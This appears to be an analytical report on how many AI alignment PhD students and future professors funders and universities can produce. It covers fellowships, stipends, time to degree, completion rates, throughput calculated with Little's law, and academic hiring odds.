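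Coefficient Giving sets no fixed stipend, so applicants propose their own budgets. It looks for cases where its money "would make a difference", and may turn down a promising student who has equivalent support elsewhere. But it will consider students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach.

The size of the funder's budget does not seem to keep the number of students low. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. At $156,000 a year each, 50 doctoral students would cost $7.8 million a year, about 5 per cent of that. The team also has to consider what else the money could buy, such as a new research organisation that produces results within a year.

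The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. All receive money for conferences and computing, among other things. Only the few the foundation calls Scholars, who ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants, also receive living expenses, for up to three years.

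The Cooperative AI Foundation tops up its Scholars' existing income to $40,000 a year, so a student with a $25,000 stipend would receive $15,000. The foundation generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, so many students in alignment groups would not qualify.

Other funders support students through their professors. The National Science Foundation awards research grants as well as fellowships, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has funded university projects on AI safety. A professor can use such grants to hire students as research assistants. This adds places where the professor wants them, but the professor must first write a successful proposal, and the places last only as long as the grant.

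The largest block of places is at SAINTS, a UKRI-supported doctoral centre at the University of York in Britain, which UKRI (2023) said would train 60 researchers in the safety of autonomous systems that use AI. If the centre spreads them over five yearly intakes, 12 students will start each year, six times as many as in the latest Buterin classes. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* offers four years of fees and, for home students starting in 2026–27, a stipend of £31,000 a year. Including the standard fee, a home student costs about £36,000 a year, or £145,000 over the degree.

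These 60 students will not all be alignment researchers. The centre covers transport, healthcare, law and philosophy, and UKRI's outline mentions self-driving cars. The Future of Life Institute gives self-driving cars as an example of work that does not automatically qualify. The York degree should produce people who can judge whether an AI system is safe to use in a hospital, but only some will have studied how to control systems more capable than people.

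Applicants to York do not need to find a supervisor first, which helps students who do not know a professor in the field. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* says that candidates begin by showing how their interests fit one of the centre's themes, and that the competition for 2027–28 will open in November or December 2026.

UKRI, Britain's public research funder, funded 22 per cent fewer doctoral starts overall in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, although its annual spending on them rose by 32 per cent in cash terms. Spending per new student therefore rose by about 69 per cent (1.32 / 0.78 = 1.69). This is only a rough measure, because each year's spending also pays for students who started earlier. UKRI expects the cost per student to keep rising, so a fixed budget will pay for fewer students.

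### Whether a fellowship adds a student

A funder that supports ten students may add fewer than ten to the field, because some of them would have done the same doctorate anyway with money from a professor or a university. The useful number is how many more alignment students there are than there would have been without the fellowship.

The lists of fellows suggest that this difference is often much smaller than the number of fellows. In Open Philanthropy's class of 2022, eight of the 11 fellows were already doctoral students when it announced the awards, and three were about to start. At least nine of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 14 fellows for 2026 were already in doctoral programmes, and one of them, Annie Ulichney at Berkeley, had a National Science Foundation fellowship. The fellows who were already enrolled had places, so their awards could add students only by freeing money for someone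 else.

Adding places was not the main purpose of either programme. Bergal's call welcomed students who already had funding, and Open Philanthropy wanted to build a community of researchers who took the long-term effects of AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute comes closer to funding additional students. It accepts existing students who would otherwise lack funding for existential safety research, and new students who plan to do it. But new students receive the money only if a doctoral programme accepts them, according to the copy of the call at Granted AI, a directory of grants. If Berkeley accepts a strong applicant, it would probably have offered them funding anyway.

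A fellowship can add an alignment researcher without increasing the number of doctoral students. Suppose a machine learning professor has a grant for work on faster training, and one of the professor's students would rather study how models deceive their overseers. With a fellowship, the student can change topic without asking the grant's funder. The student's choice is still limited, because the professor has to find the new topic interesting enough to supervise well.

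The award may also give a student more time for the doctorate. Cecil Abungu, who received a Coefficient Giving grant for a Cambridge doctorate on law and AI, said that without it he would probably have had to do other work to finance the degree. The grant may therefore have made his doctorate faster or better without adding to the number of doctorates.

A fellowship's effect on the number of places depends on what limits the group. The professor needs time, money and suitable applicants for each student, so the scarcest of them sets the number:

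places = the smallest of (students the professor can supervise, students the money can support, students the applicants can supply)

When money limits how many students a professor can take, a fellowship can add a whole student. Suppose a professor has time for six students and plenty of good applicants, but only $550,000 a year to spend on students. At $126,000 each, this pays for four and leaves $46,000. If an applicant arrives with a Buterin fellowship, the professor can take a fifth student. Raising the fellow's stipend from $40,000 to $50,000 costs $16,000 a year with overhead, so the leftover money can cover this fellow and a second one, making six students. The professor may have to find money for a sixth year when the five years of support run out.

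Now suppose the professor has plenty of grant money, so the limit is the 17 hours a week in the earlier time budget. A student on a grant takes three of those hours, including one for fundraising, and a student with a fellowship takes only two. Five students on grants use 15 hours, which leaves just enough time for a sixth student who brings a fellowship. After that, three of the first five students would have to move from grants to fellowships to free the three hours that another student on a grant would take.

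| Students in the group | Fellowships needed | Hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 7 | 17 |

In a busy group, a fellowship therefore adds about a third of a student on average. The rest of its value is the grant money it frees, which the professor might spend on computing or a postdoc. The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship paid an $80,000 stipend and $10,000 for research, less than the $110,000 a year that a doctoral fellow would cost at MIT with full tuition. A postdoc with such a fellowship can free enough of the professor's time for one more student, so funding one postdoc could add as many students as funding three doctoral fellows, if the professor has grant money for the extra student.

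A shortage of suitable applicants can limit the size of a research group. For example, a professor at a less prestigious university might have time and money for six students but recruit only two suitable people every three years. If students stay six years on average, the group will average 2/3 × 6 = 4 students, by Little's law. Awarding fellowships to those four would not fill the two empty places. A higher stipend might, if it persuades someone to accept an offer instead of taking a job in industry. With one suitable recruit a year, the group would grow to six.

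The UK government's *TechExpert* scheme offers 500 domestic doctoral students up to £10,000 a year on top of their stipend, partly to make a doctorate competitive with other careers. The scheme explains the higher stipend at York and also covers other UKRI centres, such as Intelligent Earth, which trains students to apply AI to the environment. If all 500 received the full amount, the extra pay would cost £5 million a year, enough to support about 185 more home students at UKRI's minimum stipend and standard fee. The top-up is the better use of that money only if British centres struggle to attract good applicants, and the fall in the number of new UKRI-funded doctoral students suggests that a shortage of funding is at least as serious a limit.

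Well-known alignment groups have more applicants to draw on. Open Philanthropy turned away more than 390 people in 2021. Even if only one in 20 of them was ready for a doctorate in alignment, that would have been nearly 20 students. A funder could learn more about whether a fellowship adds alignment students by following the applicants who narrowly missed out. If most of them did a doctorate on the same topic anyway, the fellowship mainly changed who paid. If many took other jobs or switched topics, it added alignment students.

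Before choosing whom to support, a funder could also ask each safety professor how many more students they would admit if someone else paid. A professor who would take two more needs money, and a fellowship for an incoming student is a good way to provide it. If the answer is none, the professor probably needs time, which release from teaching can provide. But the release would add no students unless someone also paid for them, and the four or five extra students would cost about $500,000 to $630,000 a year at $126,000 each.

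## How long the degree takes and how many students finish

Once a professor's students have secure funding, the number who graduate each year depends on how long they stay and what share of them finish.

### Time to degree

Half of the people who earned an American doctorate in computer science in 2024 finished within 5.7 years of starting the doctoral programme. The figure comes from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a questionnaire for everyone who completes a research doctorate at a US university. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* also gives the median time from two earlier starting points.

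| Median years from | Computer science | All computer and information sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the doctoral programme | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Start of graduate school | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The first row is closest to the time a student occupies a place. It may slightly overstate that time, because for some graduates the survey counts from the start of a master's degree at the same university, before they joined a professor's group. The computing median equals the 5.7 years for all fields and is slightly above the 5.3 years for engineering, according to the center's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*.

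Computing students appear to be finishing their doctorates faster. The median time from the start of graduate school was about 7.6 years for degrees completed between 2004 and 2012, according to the Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014). It was 7.8 years in 2018, according to the National Academies, and 7.0 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from the growth of doctoral programmes. A person who graduated in 2024 after five years started in 2019, while one who took eight years started in 2016, when entering classes were probably smaller. When intake is growing, quick finishers are overrepresented among each year's graduates, which lowers the median even if no individual student is faster.

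Little's law uses the average stay, which a few very slow students can raise well above the median. In the 2004–2012 data, a quarter of computing graduates took more than ten years from the start of graduate school. The Computing Research Association thought the slowest had probably taken time off or studied part-time, so they may not have occupied a professor's place throughout. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) reported how many American students in all fields had finished after each year up to the tenth. If each finished in the middle of a year, their average time was 5.5 years and their median 5.4. The median is therefore an adequate substitute for the average if few students take more than ten years.

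Departments differ more than these national figures suggest. Michigan Technological University's *Computer Science* gives a median of 7.3 years for students who graduated between 2009 and 2017. Duke University's *By the Numbers* (2024) gives 5.7 years for 2017 to 2022. Students at the most research-intensive universities finish sooner, so 5.5 years is a reasonable assumption for a safety professor's students there.

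In Britain, UKRI-supported centres such as York's fund students for four years. A student who needs another six months to write up no longer receives a stipend from the funder but still needs the supervisor to read chapters. A professor should therefore count such a student as taking about 4.5 years if time limits how many students they can supervise, and four years if money does.

### How many students finish

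The most detailed completion figures for American computing cover students who started in the 1990s. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, collected data on 17 computing programmes. Of the students who entered between 1992 and 1995, 41.5 per cent had finished their doctorate ten years later, 51.4 per cent had left, and 7 per cent had done neither. In engineering, 63.6 per cent had finished.

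These students' ten years included the dot-com boom, and the Computing Research Association suggested that computing students may have had more temptation and opportunity than others to leave. A quarter of them left within two years, compared with 14.5 per cent of engineering students.

Later evidence suggests that completion has improved. When the Council's study came out, Inside Higher Ed reported that the data showed signs that attrition was falling outside the humanities. The University of California (2014) found that ten-year completion in engineering and computer science had risen by nine percentage points since its previous study. It said one possible reason was the growing share of international students, who finish more often. In Sowell's figures for engineering, 70 per cent of international students finished within ten years, against 59 per cent of domestic students. A student visa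 usually depends on staying enrolled, which gives international students a stronger reason to stay. Temporary visa holders earned 58 per cent of American computer science doctorates in 2024.

Two departments give more recent rates for computing alone. At Duke University, 64 per cent of doctoral students received the doctorate, 14 per cent left with a master's degree and 22 per cent had some other outcome. The University of North Texas's *Computer Sci and Engineering-PHD* (2018) gives ten-year rates of 80, 71 and 44 per cent for students who entered in 2006, 2007 and 2008, an average of 65 per cent. The differences between years are probably mostly chance, since entering classes of only five, seven and nine students, with four, five and four graduates, would produce these rates.

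The central estimate is that 75 per cent of a safety professor's students finish, which is higher than either department's figure. Applicants who want to work on alignment have often chosen their subject before they apply, and well-known groups can pick from many of them, so completion should be higher than in an average department. But these students can also leave for jobs at AI companies before they graduate, so Duke's 64 per cent is a sensible cautious estimate.

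Throughput also depends on how long students who don't finish stay before leaving. In Sowell's data for all fields, 6 per cent of students had left after one year, 14 per cent after two, 20 per cent after three and 31 per cent after ten. Assuming that students leave in the middle of a year, those who left had stayed three years on average. Computing students left a little earlier. Half of those who left within ten years did so in the first two, so their median stay was about two years, though the average is probably closer to three because some leave very late.

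### From places to graduates

These figures make it possible to calculate throughput. Suppose a professor has S places. A fraction c of the students finish after T years on average, and the rest leave after D years. The average stay, W, weights the two groups by their size:

W = cT + (1 − c)D

By Little's law, S ÷ W students depart each year. A fraction c of them depart with a doctorate, so

graduates per year = cS ÷ W

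If 75 per cent of students finish, taking 5.5 years, and the rest leave after two years, the average time a student holds a place is W = 0.75 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.625 years. A professor with six places then produces 0.75 × 6 ÷ 4.625 = 0.97 graduates a year.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by c shows how many years of a place it takes to produce one graduate:

years of a place per graduate = W ÷ c = T + D × (1 − c) ÷ c

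In the central case this is 5.5 + 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 6.17 years. The graduate uses 5.5 years, and the other two-thirds of a year is their share of the time spent on students who left. At the $126,000 a year given earlier for an MIT student, one graduate costs about $777,000, including $84,000 for students who left.

The table changes the assumptions, starting from the central case each time.

| Assumption changed | Graduates per year |
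|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Leavers stay three years | 0.92 |
| 64 per cent finish | 0.91 |
| 90 per cent finish | 1.05 |
| Finishers take 4.5 years | 1.16 |
| Finishers take seven years | 0.78 |
| The professor has four students | 0.65 |

Shortening the degree by a year raises throughput by 19 per cent, while raising completion from 75 to 90 per cent adds only 8 per cent. A department that wants more graduates might gain more by helping slow students finish sooner than by persuading early leavers to stay. But the final year may be when students first run a project of their own, and if cutting it leaves graduates with less practice in choosing questions, fewer may become research leads.

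The 4.5-year figure in the table also applies to a British group of the same size with the same completion rate.

The formula assumes that the professor fills every place as soon as it opens. Most departments admit students once a year, so a place that opens in January normally stays empty until autumn. If each place is empty for six months between students, the central estimate falls from 0.97 to 6 × 0.75 ÷ 5.125 = 0.88. Professors can avoid some of this loss by admitting a new student shortly before an older one is due to finish, if they can pay for both during the overlap.

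### Why most professors graduate fewer students

The median computing programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. That rate, one graduate per professor every 2.2 years, is less than half the central estimate.

Group size explains most of the gap. The average professor has about four students, not six, and the formula gives 0.65 graduates a year for a group of four.

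Attrition and growth account for some of the rest. The 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025 had 10,056 computer science doctoral students and awarded 1,351 doctorates in 2025, or 7.4 students for each doctorate. This ratio differs from the time to degree because it also includes students who will leave without a doctorate. In a group of constant size, it equals W ÷ c, the years of a place per graduate, which is longer than the time to degree unless everyone finishes.

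Growth raises the ratio of students to graduates further, because this year's graduates come from the smaller classes of several years ago while the student count includes larger recent ones. The same departments had 8,059 students and 897 doctorates in 2020, a ratio of 9.0. The ratio fell by 1.6 over the next five years because the number of graduates caught up with earlier growth in admissions, and probably also because some students delayed by the pandemic finished. The fall does not mean that the typical doctorate became 1.6 years shorter.

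Dividing four students per professor by 7.4 years gives 0.54 graduates per professor a year. The remaining difference from 0.45 may arise because 0.45 is the figure for the median programme. If large programmes have more students per professor, the median programme will produce fewer graduates per professor than the average across all professors. The student and doctorate counts also came from sets of departments that were not exactly the same.

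New professors lower the figure too. A third of tenure-track faculty are assistant professors, most of whom have not yet had a student graduate. If none of them had any graduates, a programme with 0.45 doctorates per professor would have about 0.67 for each of the others. This is close to the formula's result for an established group of four, so an established safety professor with six students could still produce nearly one graduate a year despite the low national figure. Applying that rate to every professor who works on safety would probably overestimate the number of graduates.

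### More graduates now, fewer new students

The 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in 2025, 16 per cent more than the year before and 51 per cent more than in 2020. But they enrolled 1,446 new computer science students, 15 per cent fewer than in 2024.

The number of graduates will probably not fall immediately, although the Computing Research Association thinks that 2025 may be at or near the peak. The largest entering class of recent years started in 2021, and its typical member, taking 5.7 years, will graduate in 2027. The 86 departments that gave a forecast also expected 2,001 doctorates in the following year, or 23 each, compared with an average of 20 in the 109 departments that reported doctorates for 2025. The two sets differ, so the forecast is only a weak sign of further growth.

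Most students who started in 2025 will graduate around 2031. If they finish at the same rate as the class before them, there will be about 15 per cent fewer graduates than from that class. The Computing Research Association also expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s, and so fewer candidates for professorships and postdoctoral posts. A safety professor with money and good applicants could still fill a group, but fewer graduates from the rest of machine learning would be available to move into alignment.

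International applications to the 63 departments rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications by 44 per cent, so a lack of applications does not explain the smaller intake. Some of the increase may be the same people applying to more departments. Even so, the evidence fits a shortage of money, supervisors and visas better than a loss of interest.

Visas matter because at least 64 per cent of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 were not US residents. If a fifth of those students could not enter the country and departments did not replace them, the intake would fall by 13 per cent. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of falling computing enrolments, although the steepest fall was in master's programmes. The National Academies warned that international students are sensitive to unpredictable US immigration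 policy and to competition from other countries. British or Canadian safety professors might recruit some of the students American departments lose.

The number of possible supervisors is falling as well. The 89 departments with a complete record had 6.6 per cent fewer assistant professors in 2025 than in 2024, 1.1 per cent fewer associate professors and 5.4 per cent fewer full professors. This was the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks had shrunk in the same year. But departments planned to increase their number of assistant professors by 11.5 per cent within a year.

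Departments may struggle to fill new posts. They tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303, or 78 per cent. In 45 of 98 responses about why a post of any kind was still vacant, departments said that candidates had turned down offers, and in only 21 that they had not found a suitable person, according to the Computing Research Association. A donor who pays for a new chair in AI safety may therefore find that the department readily agrees to create it but the preferred candidate turns it down.

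### Students and supervisors who leave early

AI companies could now draw doctoral students away before they finish, as internet companies did in the 1990s. A student who can already train and study large models may be able to get a job long before the dissertation is ready. If completion in a safety group with six places fell to 60 per cent, and those who left did so after three years on average, the group would produce 0.80 graduates a year instead of 0.97.

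A student who leaves without finishing after four years to join a company's safety team has had much of the training and might still become an alignment research lead. A forecast based only on doctoral graduates would miss them. A student who leaves in the second year to work on an unrelated product has taken less of the professor's time, but the field gains nothing from that doctoral place.

A student who takes a year's leave to go to a company may come back, so the professor hesitates to give the place to someone else. If the student resigns at the end of the year, the place may have been empty for most of it. The Computing Research Association mentions uncertainty about whether students on leave will return as one reason departments find attrition hard to measure.

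Supervisors leave too. Of the 267 departures that computing departments reported in 2025, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to another academic post and 20 were moves to jobs outside universities. Professors usually plan retirement years ahead and stop admitting students before they go, but a move can happen in the middle of a student's doctorate.

If the 109 departments that reported on departures were of average size, they had about 3,700 tenure-track professors. If all 121 moves were by such professors, 3.3 per cent of them moved in a year. At that rate, a student would have roughly a one-in-six chance of losing their supervisor in this way over 5.7 years. This estimate is probably a little high, because some of those who moved may have been teaching staff.

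When a supervisor moves to another university, some students can follow. They may have to meet new course requirements, and a partner or a visa may make moving difficult. Others stay and finish under a colleague, with the original supervisor advising from a distance. In alignment, a department may have only one professor who can judge the work. A student two years into a project on deceptive models could end up with a supervisor who knows machine learning but would prefer a different dissertation topic. A second safety professor in the same department would help, even if the two ran separate groups.

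A professor who spends a year at a company or on research leave can often keep meeting existing students. The larger loss may come later, if they admit no new students that year. If a professor normally admits 1.3 students a year and 75 per cent of them finish, skipping one year of admissions means about one fewer graduate five or six years later.

New professors wait longest for their first graduate. A professor who starts in autumn 2027 may recruit that winter and have a first student start in autumn 2028. If the doctorate takes 5.5 years, that student graduates in spring 2034, six and a half years after the professor started. American universities commonly decide on an assistant professor's tenure after about six years, so the decision can come before the first student finishes. A professor who is denied tenure then has to leave just as the group begins to produce graduates.

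Some professors can shorten the wait for their first graduate. A department may let them take part in admissions before they arrive, which saves a year. They can also take on students already enrolled, such as a second-year student who wants to switch to alignment or one whose supervisor has moved away. Such a student might graduate within four years of the professor's arrival.

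## How many graduates become professors and supervise in turn

A doctoral graduate who becomes a safety professor can train more students, so part of the benefit of a doctorate comes a generation later. Few computing PhDs become professors, and most leave universities as soon as they graduate.

### First jobs after the doctorate

In the Computing Research Association's 2025 Taulbee Survey, American departments knew what 1,515 of their new PhD graduates had gone on to do. Of these, 935 (61.7 per cent) went into industry and 488 (32.2 per cent) into academia. Another 44 went into government, 37 were self-employed or doing something else, and 11 were unemployed.

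The departments did not know what had happened to another 578 graduates, 28 per cent of the total. If all of them had stayed in academia, academia's share would be 51 per cent, and if none had, it would be 23 per cent. Departments seem to lose track of a larger share of their graduates than they used to. A presentation on the survey, published by the Council of Graduate Schools, gave the unknown share in the 2010 round as about 15 per cent.

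"Academia" here includes postdocs as well as professors and teaching staff. The Survey of Earned Doctorates shows how much difference this makes. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* covers 2,256 people who graduated in 2024. Of these, 19.6 per cent had definite plans for a postdoc and 56.5 per cent had a definite job. Three in ten of the jobs were in academia, and 61.4 per cent of those academic jobs were on the tenure track. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of graduates who went straight into a tenure-track post:

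0.565 × 0.303 × 0.614 = 10.5 per cent

More than half of the graduates who stayed in academia were starting as postdocs. The National Academies put the survey's response rate above 90 per cent, so it has far fewer gaps than the departments' reports. But it records only plans, and 22 per cent of the graduates were still looking for a job or a place to study.

The split between industry and academia also changes quickly. In the departments that report every year, academia's share of known first jobs fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025, while industry's rose from 54.8 to 61.4 per cent. According to an older history by the Computing Research Association, about half of new PhDs went into academia between 1985 and 1990, but by 1997 nearly 60 per cent were going into industry. A forecast based on a single year could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

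A tenure-track post does not always come with doctoral students. The 10.5 per cent amounts to about 237 people. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, new doctors made up 17 per cent of the assistant professors whose previous position was known. If the same share applies to all 303 assistant professorships that departments filled in 2025, new doctors took about 52 of them. Only 101 of the 226 departments that the association invited reported on hiring. Scaling up to all 226 gives about 115 new doctors, roughly half of the 237. The other half probably went to colleges without doctoral programmes, departments of other subjects or universities abroad, and many of them will not be able to admit doctoral students, though some will.

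### The academic reproduction number

In *Too many PhD graduates or too few academic job openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) define an academic R0 as the average number of doctoral graduates a professor produces over a career. They borrowed the term from epidemiology, where R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If the number of professorships stays fixed, each professor leaves only one vacancy, so only one of the R0 graduates can become a professor.

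Their example was MIT, which had about 1,000 professors, searched for about 50 new ones a year and awarded about 500 doctorates a year. If 50 new professors a year are enough to keep the number at 1,000, Little's law gives the average career:

career length = 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 years

Each professor produces half a graduate a year, so

R0 = 0.5 × 20 = 10

and one graduate in ten can replace a professor. For American engineering as a whole the authors found an R0 of 7.8, which means that 12.8 per cent of graduates can do so.

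Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* and found an average R0 of 8.1. A graduate's chance of a tenure-track post fell from 18.5 per cent in 2006 to 10.9 per cent in 2014, then levelled off between 11 and 12 per cent. For computer science from 2018 to 2021, their figures imply a chance of just over 12 per cent, or an R0 of about eight.

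The Taulbee figure of 0.45 doctorates per professor a year gives a slightly higher R0 for computing:

R0 = 0.45 × 20 = 9

On this estimate, one computing graduate in nine can become a professor, but the result is sensitive to career length. Departments lost 166 people in 2025, not counting those who moved to other academic posts. That was about 4.5 per cent of their estimated tenure-track faculty, which implies an average career of 22 years. Some of the 166 were probably teaching staff, so tenure-track careers may be longer. A 25-year career would raise R0 to 11 and lower a graduate's chance of becoming a professor to one in 11.

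An established safety professor with six students produces 0.97 graduates a year, but a new professor may produce none for the first six and a half years. That makes about 13 graduates over a 20-year career. If they compete for computing posts on equal terms with everyone else, 13 ÷ 9, or about 1.4, of them will become professors. The number of safety professors can therefore grow even when computing departments don't, because safety graduates can win posts that would otherwise go to other computing researchers. This growth is slow, since a professor takes a whole career to produce about 1.4 successors, and it assumes that all of them keep working on safety.

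The fixed number of vacancies applies to computing as a whole, so it would be a mistake to calculate an R0 for alignment alone. Roy and colleagues found an R0 of 17.3 for environmental engineering but only 3.7 for departments that combined it with civil engineering. When they pooled both groups with civil engineering, the figure was 6.3. Universities had reported similar people under different headings. Universities rarely advertise posts specifically in alignment, but alignment graduates can apply for posts in machine learning, robotics or cognitive science, so counting only alignment posts would make their odds look worse than they are.

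### Graduates who do not want a professorship, and departments that grow

The figure of one in nine assumes that the number of posts is fixed, and it counts every graduate as a possible candidate. A short derivation removes both restrictions. Let F be the number of posts, T the length of a career in years, r the yearly growth in posts and α the share of graduates who want one. Each year F ÷ T professors leave and universities create rF posts, so there are F ÷ T + rF vacancies. The professors produce F × R0 ÷ T graduates, of whom a share α apply. There are enough vacancies for all the applicants if

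α × F × R0 ÷ T ≤ F ÷ T + rF

Multiplying both sides by T and dividing by F and α gives

R0 ≤ (1 + rT) ÷ α

In the MIT example, R0 is 10 and T is 20. If the number of posts doesn't grow, every applicant can find one only if at most a tenth of graduates want one. If half want one, posts have to grow by (0.5 × 10 − 1) ÷ 20 = 20 per cent a year. No large field can keep that up for long, since posts would double about every four years.

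The table applies the formula to computing, with an R0 of nine and a 20-year career.

| Yearly growth in posts | Vacancies for each professor who leaves | Chance of a post for any graduate | Chance if half of graduates want one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 per cent | 0.6 | 7 per cent | 13 per cent |
| None | 1.0 | 11 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 2.3 per cent | 1.5 | 16 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.0 | 22 per cent | 44 per cent |
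| 20 per cent | 5.0 | 56 per cent | More posts than applicants |

The 2.3 per cent is the average yearly growth in tenure-track faculty between 2020 and 2025. A single year's change is a poor value for r. Faculty numbers fell by nearly 5 per cent in 2025, and at that rate the formula gives almost no vacancies, yet departments still filled hundreds of posts.

The share of graduates who want a post matters at least as much as growth. Roy and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students, of whom fewer than half wanted a long-term career in academia. In computing the share may be lower, because industry pays well and offers research jobs. If only the 32 per cent who take a first job in academia want a professorship, the one-in-nine chance for all graduates becomes about one in three for those who want the post. Roy and colleagues give a similar figure for postdocs in the physical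 sciences and engineering, about 33 per cent of whom find a tenure-track post within five or six years of the doctorate. But the share who want a post also depends on the odds, because some students stop wanting to be professors when they see how few posts there are, and more of them might apply if there were more.

A student determined to become a safety professor therefore has a much higher chance of doing so than the headline figure. A funder who wants more safety professors can't prevent all of the losses by paying for new chairs, because some graduates prefer to work on a company's safety team.

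### A check against actual hiring

Departments' hiring reports provide a separate estimate. The 101 departments that reported on hiring filled an average of 3.0 assistant professorships each in 2025, and the 109 that reported their doctorate numbers awarded an average of 20.2. Dividing the first average by the second suggests that 15 per cent of graduates become assistant professors, but this is too high because some of the new assistant professors were already working at another university.

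Of the 218 new assistant professors whose previous position was known, 38 per cent had recently been postdocs, 34 per cent came from other universities and 17 per cent had just finished a doctorate. Most of the remaining 11 per cent presumably came from industry. A professor who changes universities fills one post and vacates another, so the move does not change how many people can enter the profession. Counting only postdocs and new doctoral graduates leaves 1.65 entrants per department, or one for every 12 doctorates. Including those from industry raises this to about one for every ten.

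Some entrants trained elsewhere. *Core–periphery structure in directed networks* uses data on 5,032 computer science professors at 205 American and Canadian institutions in 2011–12, 87 per cent of whom had doctorates from one of those institutions. If 13 per cent of new entrants still come from outside that group, the chance falls to between one in 12 and one in 14.

Other adjustments raise the estimate. Most postdocs who found posts in 2025 had graduated a few years earlier, in smaller classes, so comparing them with 2025's record number of doctorates makes the odds look too low. The hiring data also leave out posts in other subjects and at universities without computing doctorates. Since some errors lower the estimate and others raise it, one in nine is a reasonable, perhaps slightly generous, estimate for posts that come with doctoral students.

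Direct counts of where graduates end up give higher figures. For *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*, Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019) searched the internet for all 10,886 people who earned a doctorate there between 2000 and 2015. In 2016, 26 per cent of them were tenure-track professors, more than twice the share that R0 implies for computing. The count included professorships at any university and graduates from every discipline, including some disciplines with far fewer jobs outside academia than computing. Toronto is also a leading university, so its graduates probably do better than average when they apply for professorships.

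### Why a young field is different

The formula assumes that the same proportion of professors leaves every year, whatever their ages. In practice, professors leave mostly when they retire, and American universities have had no compulsory retirement age since 1994. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) simulates a faculty that people join and leave at rates that depend on their age. Vacancies in the model come from departures and new posts.

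A young field has very few professors near retirement, so nearly all its vacancies are new posts. If everyone stays exactly T years and the field has been growing steadily at rate r, the 1 + rT in the formula becomes

rT ÷ (1 − e^(−rT))

where e is about 2.718. At 20 per cent growth and T = 20, this gives about 4.1 vacancies where the simple formula gives 5.0. At 2.3 per cent it gives 1.25, and the chance for a computing graduate drops from 16 to 14 per cent.

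The bigger difference appears when growth stops. Suppose a field has 30 professors and universities add six posts a year for five years. At 0.45 graduates per professor each year, the first 30 produce about 13 graduates a year, and the six new posts are enough for nearly half of them. When universities stop adding posts, the field has 60 professors. Once their groups are established, they might graduate 0.65 students each per year, or 39 in total. Even if one professor in 20 leaves each year, there are only three vacancies, or one for every 13 graduates. Since most of the 60 are young, there may be fewer than three vacancies a year for a long time.

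During the expansion, most of the new posts would also have to go to people who trained in machine learning or another subject and moved into alignment. A professor appointed in the first year may not have a graduate until the expansion is over, and that graduate may then spend two years as a postdoc. Persuading an existing professor to change topic can add a supervisor years before any new doctoral student could become one.

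German universities went through two expansions of this kind, one in the 1970s, when governments wanted to educate far more people, and one in the 1990s, after reunification. *The Hog Cycle of Law Professors* examines how many people qualified each year for a German law professorship through the habilitation, an advanced qualification taken after the doctorate. The number peaked after each expansion. Across four versions of the statistical model, every 100 extra people who qualified in one year were associated with between 26 and 56 fewer eight years later, which is roughly how long candidates take to qualify. Young lawyers probably saw a crowded market and chose other careers, so fewer of them were ready when the crowding eased. The model is based on only 42 years of data, and other changes in the legal profession could have produced part of the pattern.

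An alignment funder could cause the same cycle by paying for many chairs at once and then none. Spreading the same chairs over a longer period would give students starting a doctorate now a better chance of finding a post when they finish, but the field would have fewer supervisors in the meantime.

### A few universities train most professors

With a fixed number of posts, the average professor has one successor, but the number varies greatly between universities. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) records where 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors, who worked at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020, earned their doctorates. Four-fifths of those with American doctorates had trained at 20.4 per cent of universities. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford together had trained 13.8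 per cent of these professors.

These universities are large, but Wapman and colleagues found that size alone did not explain their share. They also ranked universities by prestige, placing a university high if other high-ranking universities hire its graduates. In mathematics and computing, only 13 per cent of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. Because most people move down the ranking, the typical professor can expect to train fewer future professors than their own supervisor did, by a factor of 2.4.

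Suppose the top fifth of universities employ 40 per cent of all professors and train 80 per cent of the next generation. Each of their professors then has two successors on average, and each professor elsewhere has a third of one. A safety professor at a top university would produce six times as many future professors as one elsewhere, even if both graduated the same number of students.

The gap widens after hiring, since professors who trained at universities that produce few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year. A funder who wants to produce more professors therefore has reason to pay for a chair in AI safety at a university such as Berkeley. The gap matters much less for training researchers to work at companies and non-profits, whose hiring the study did not cover.

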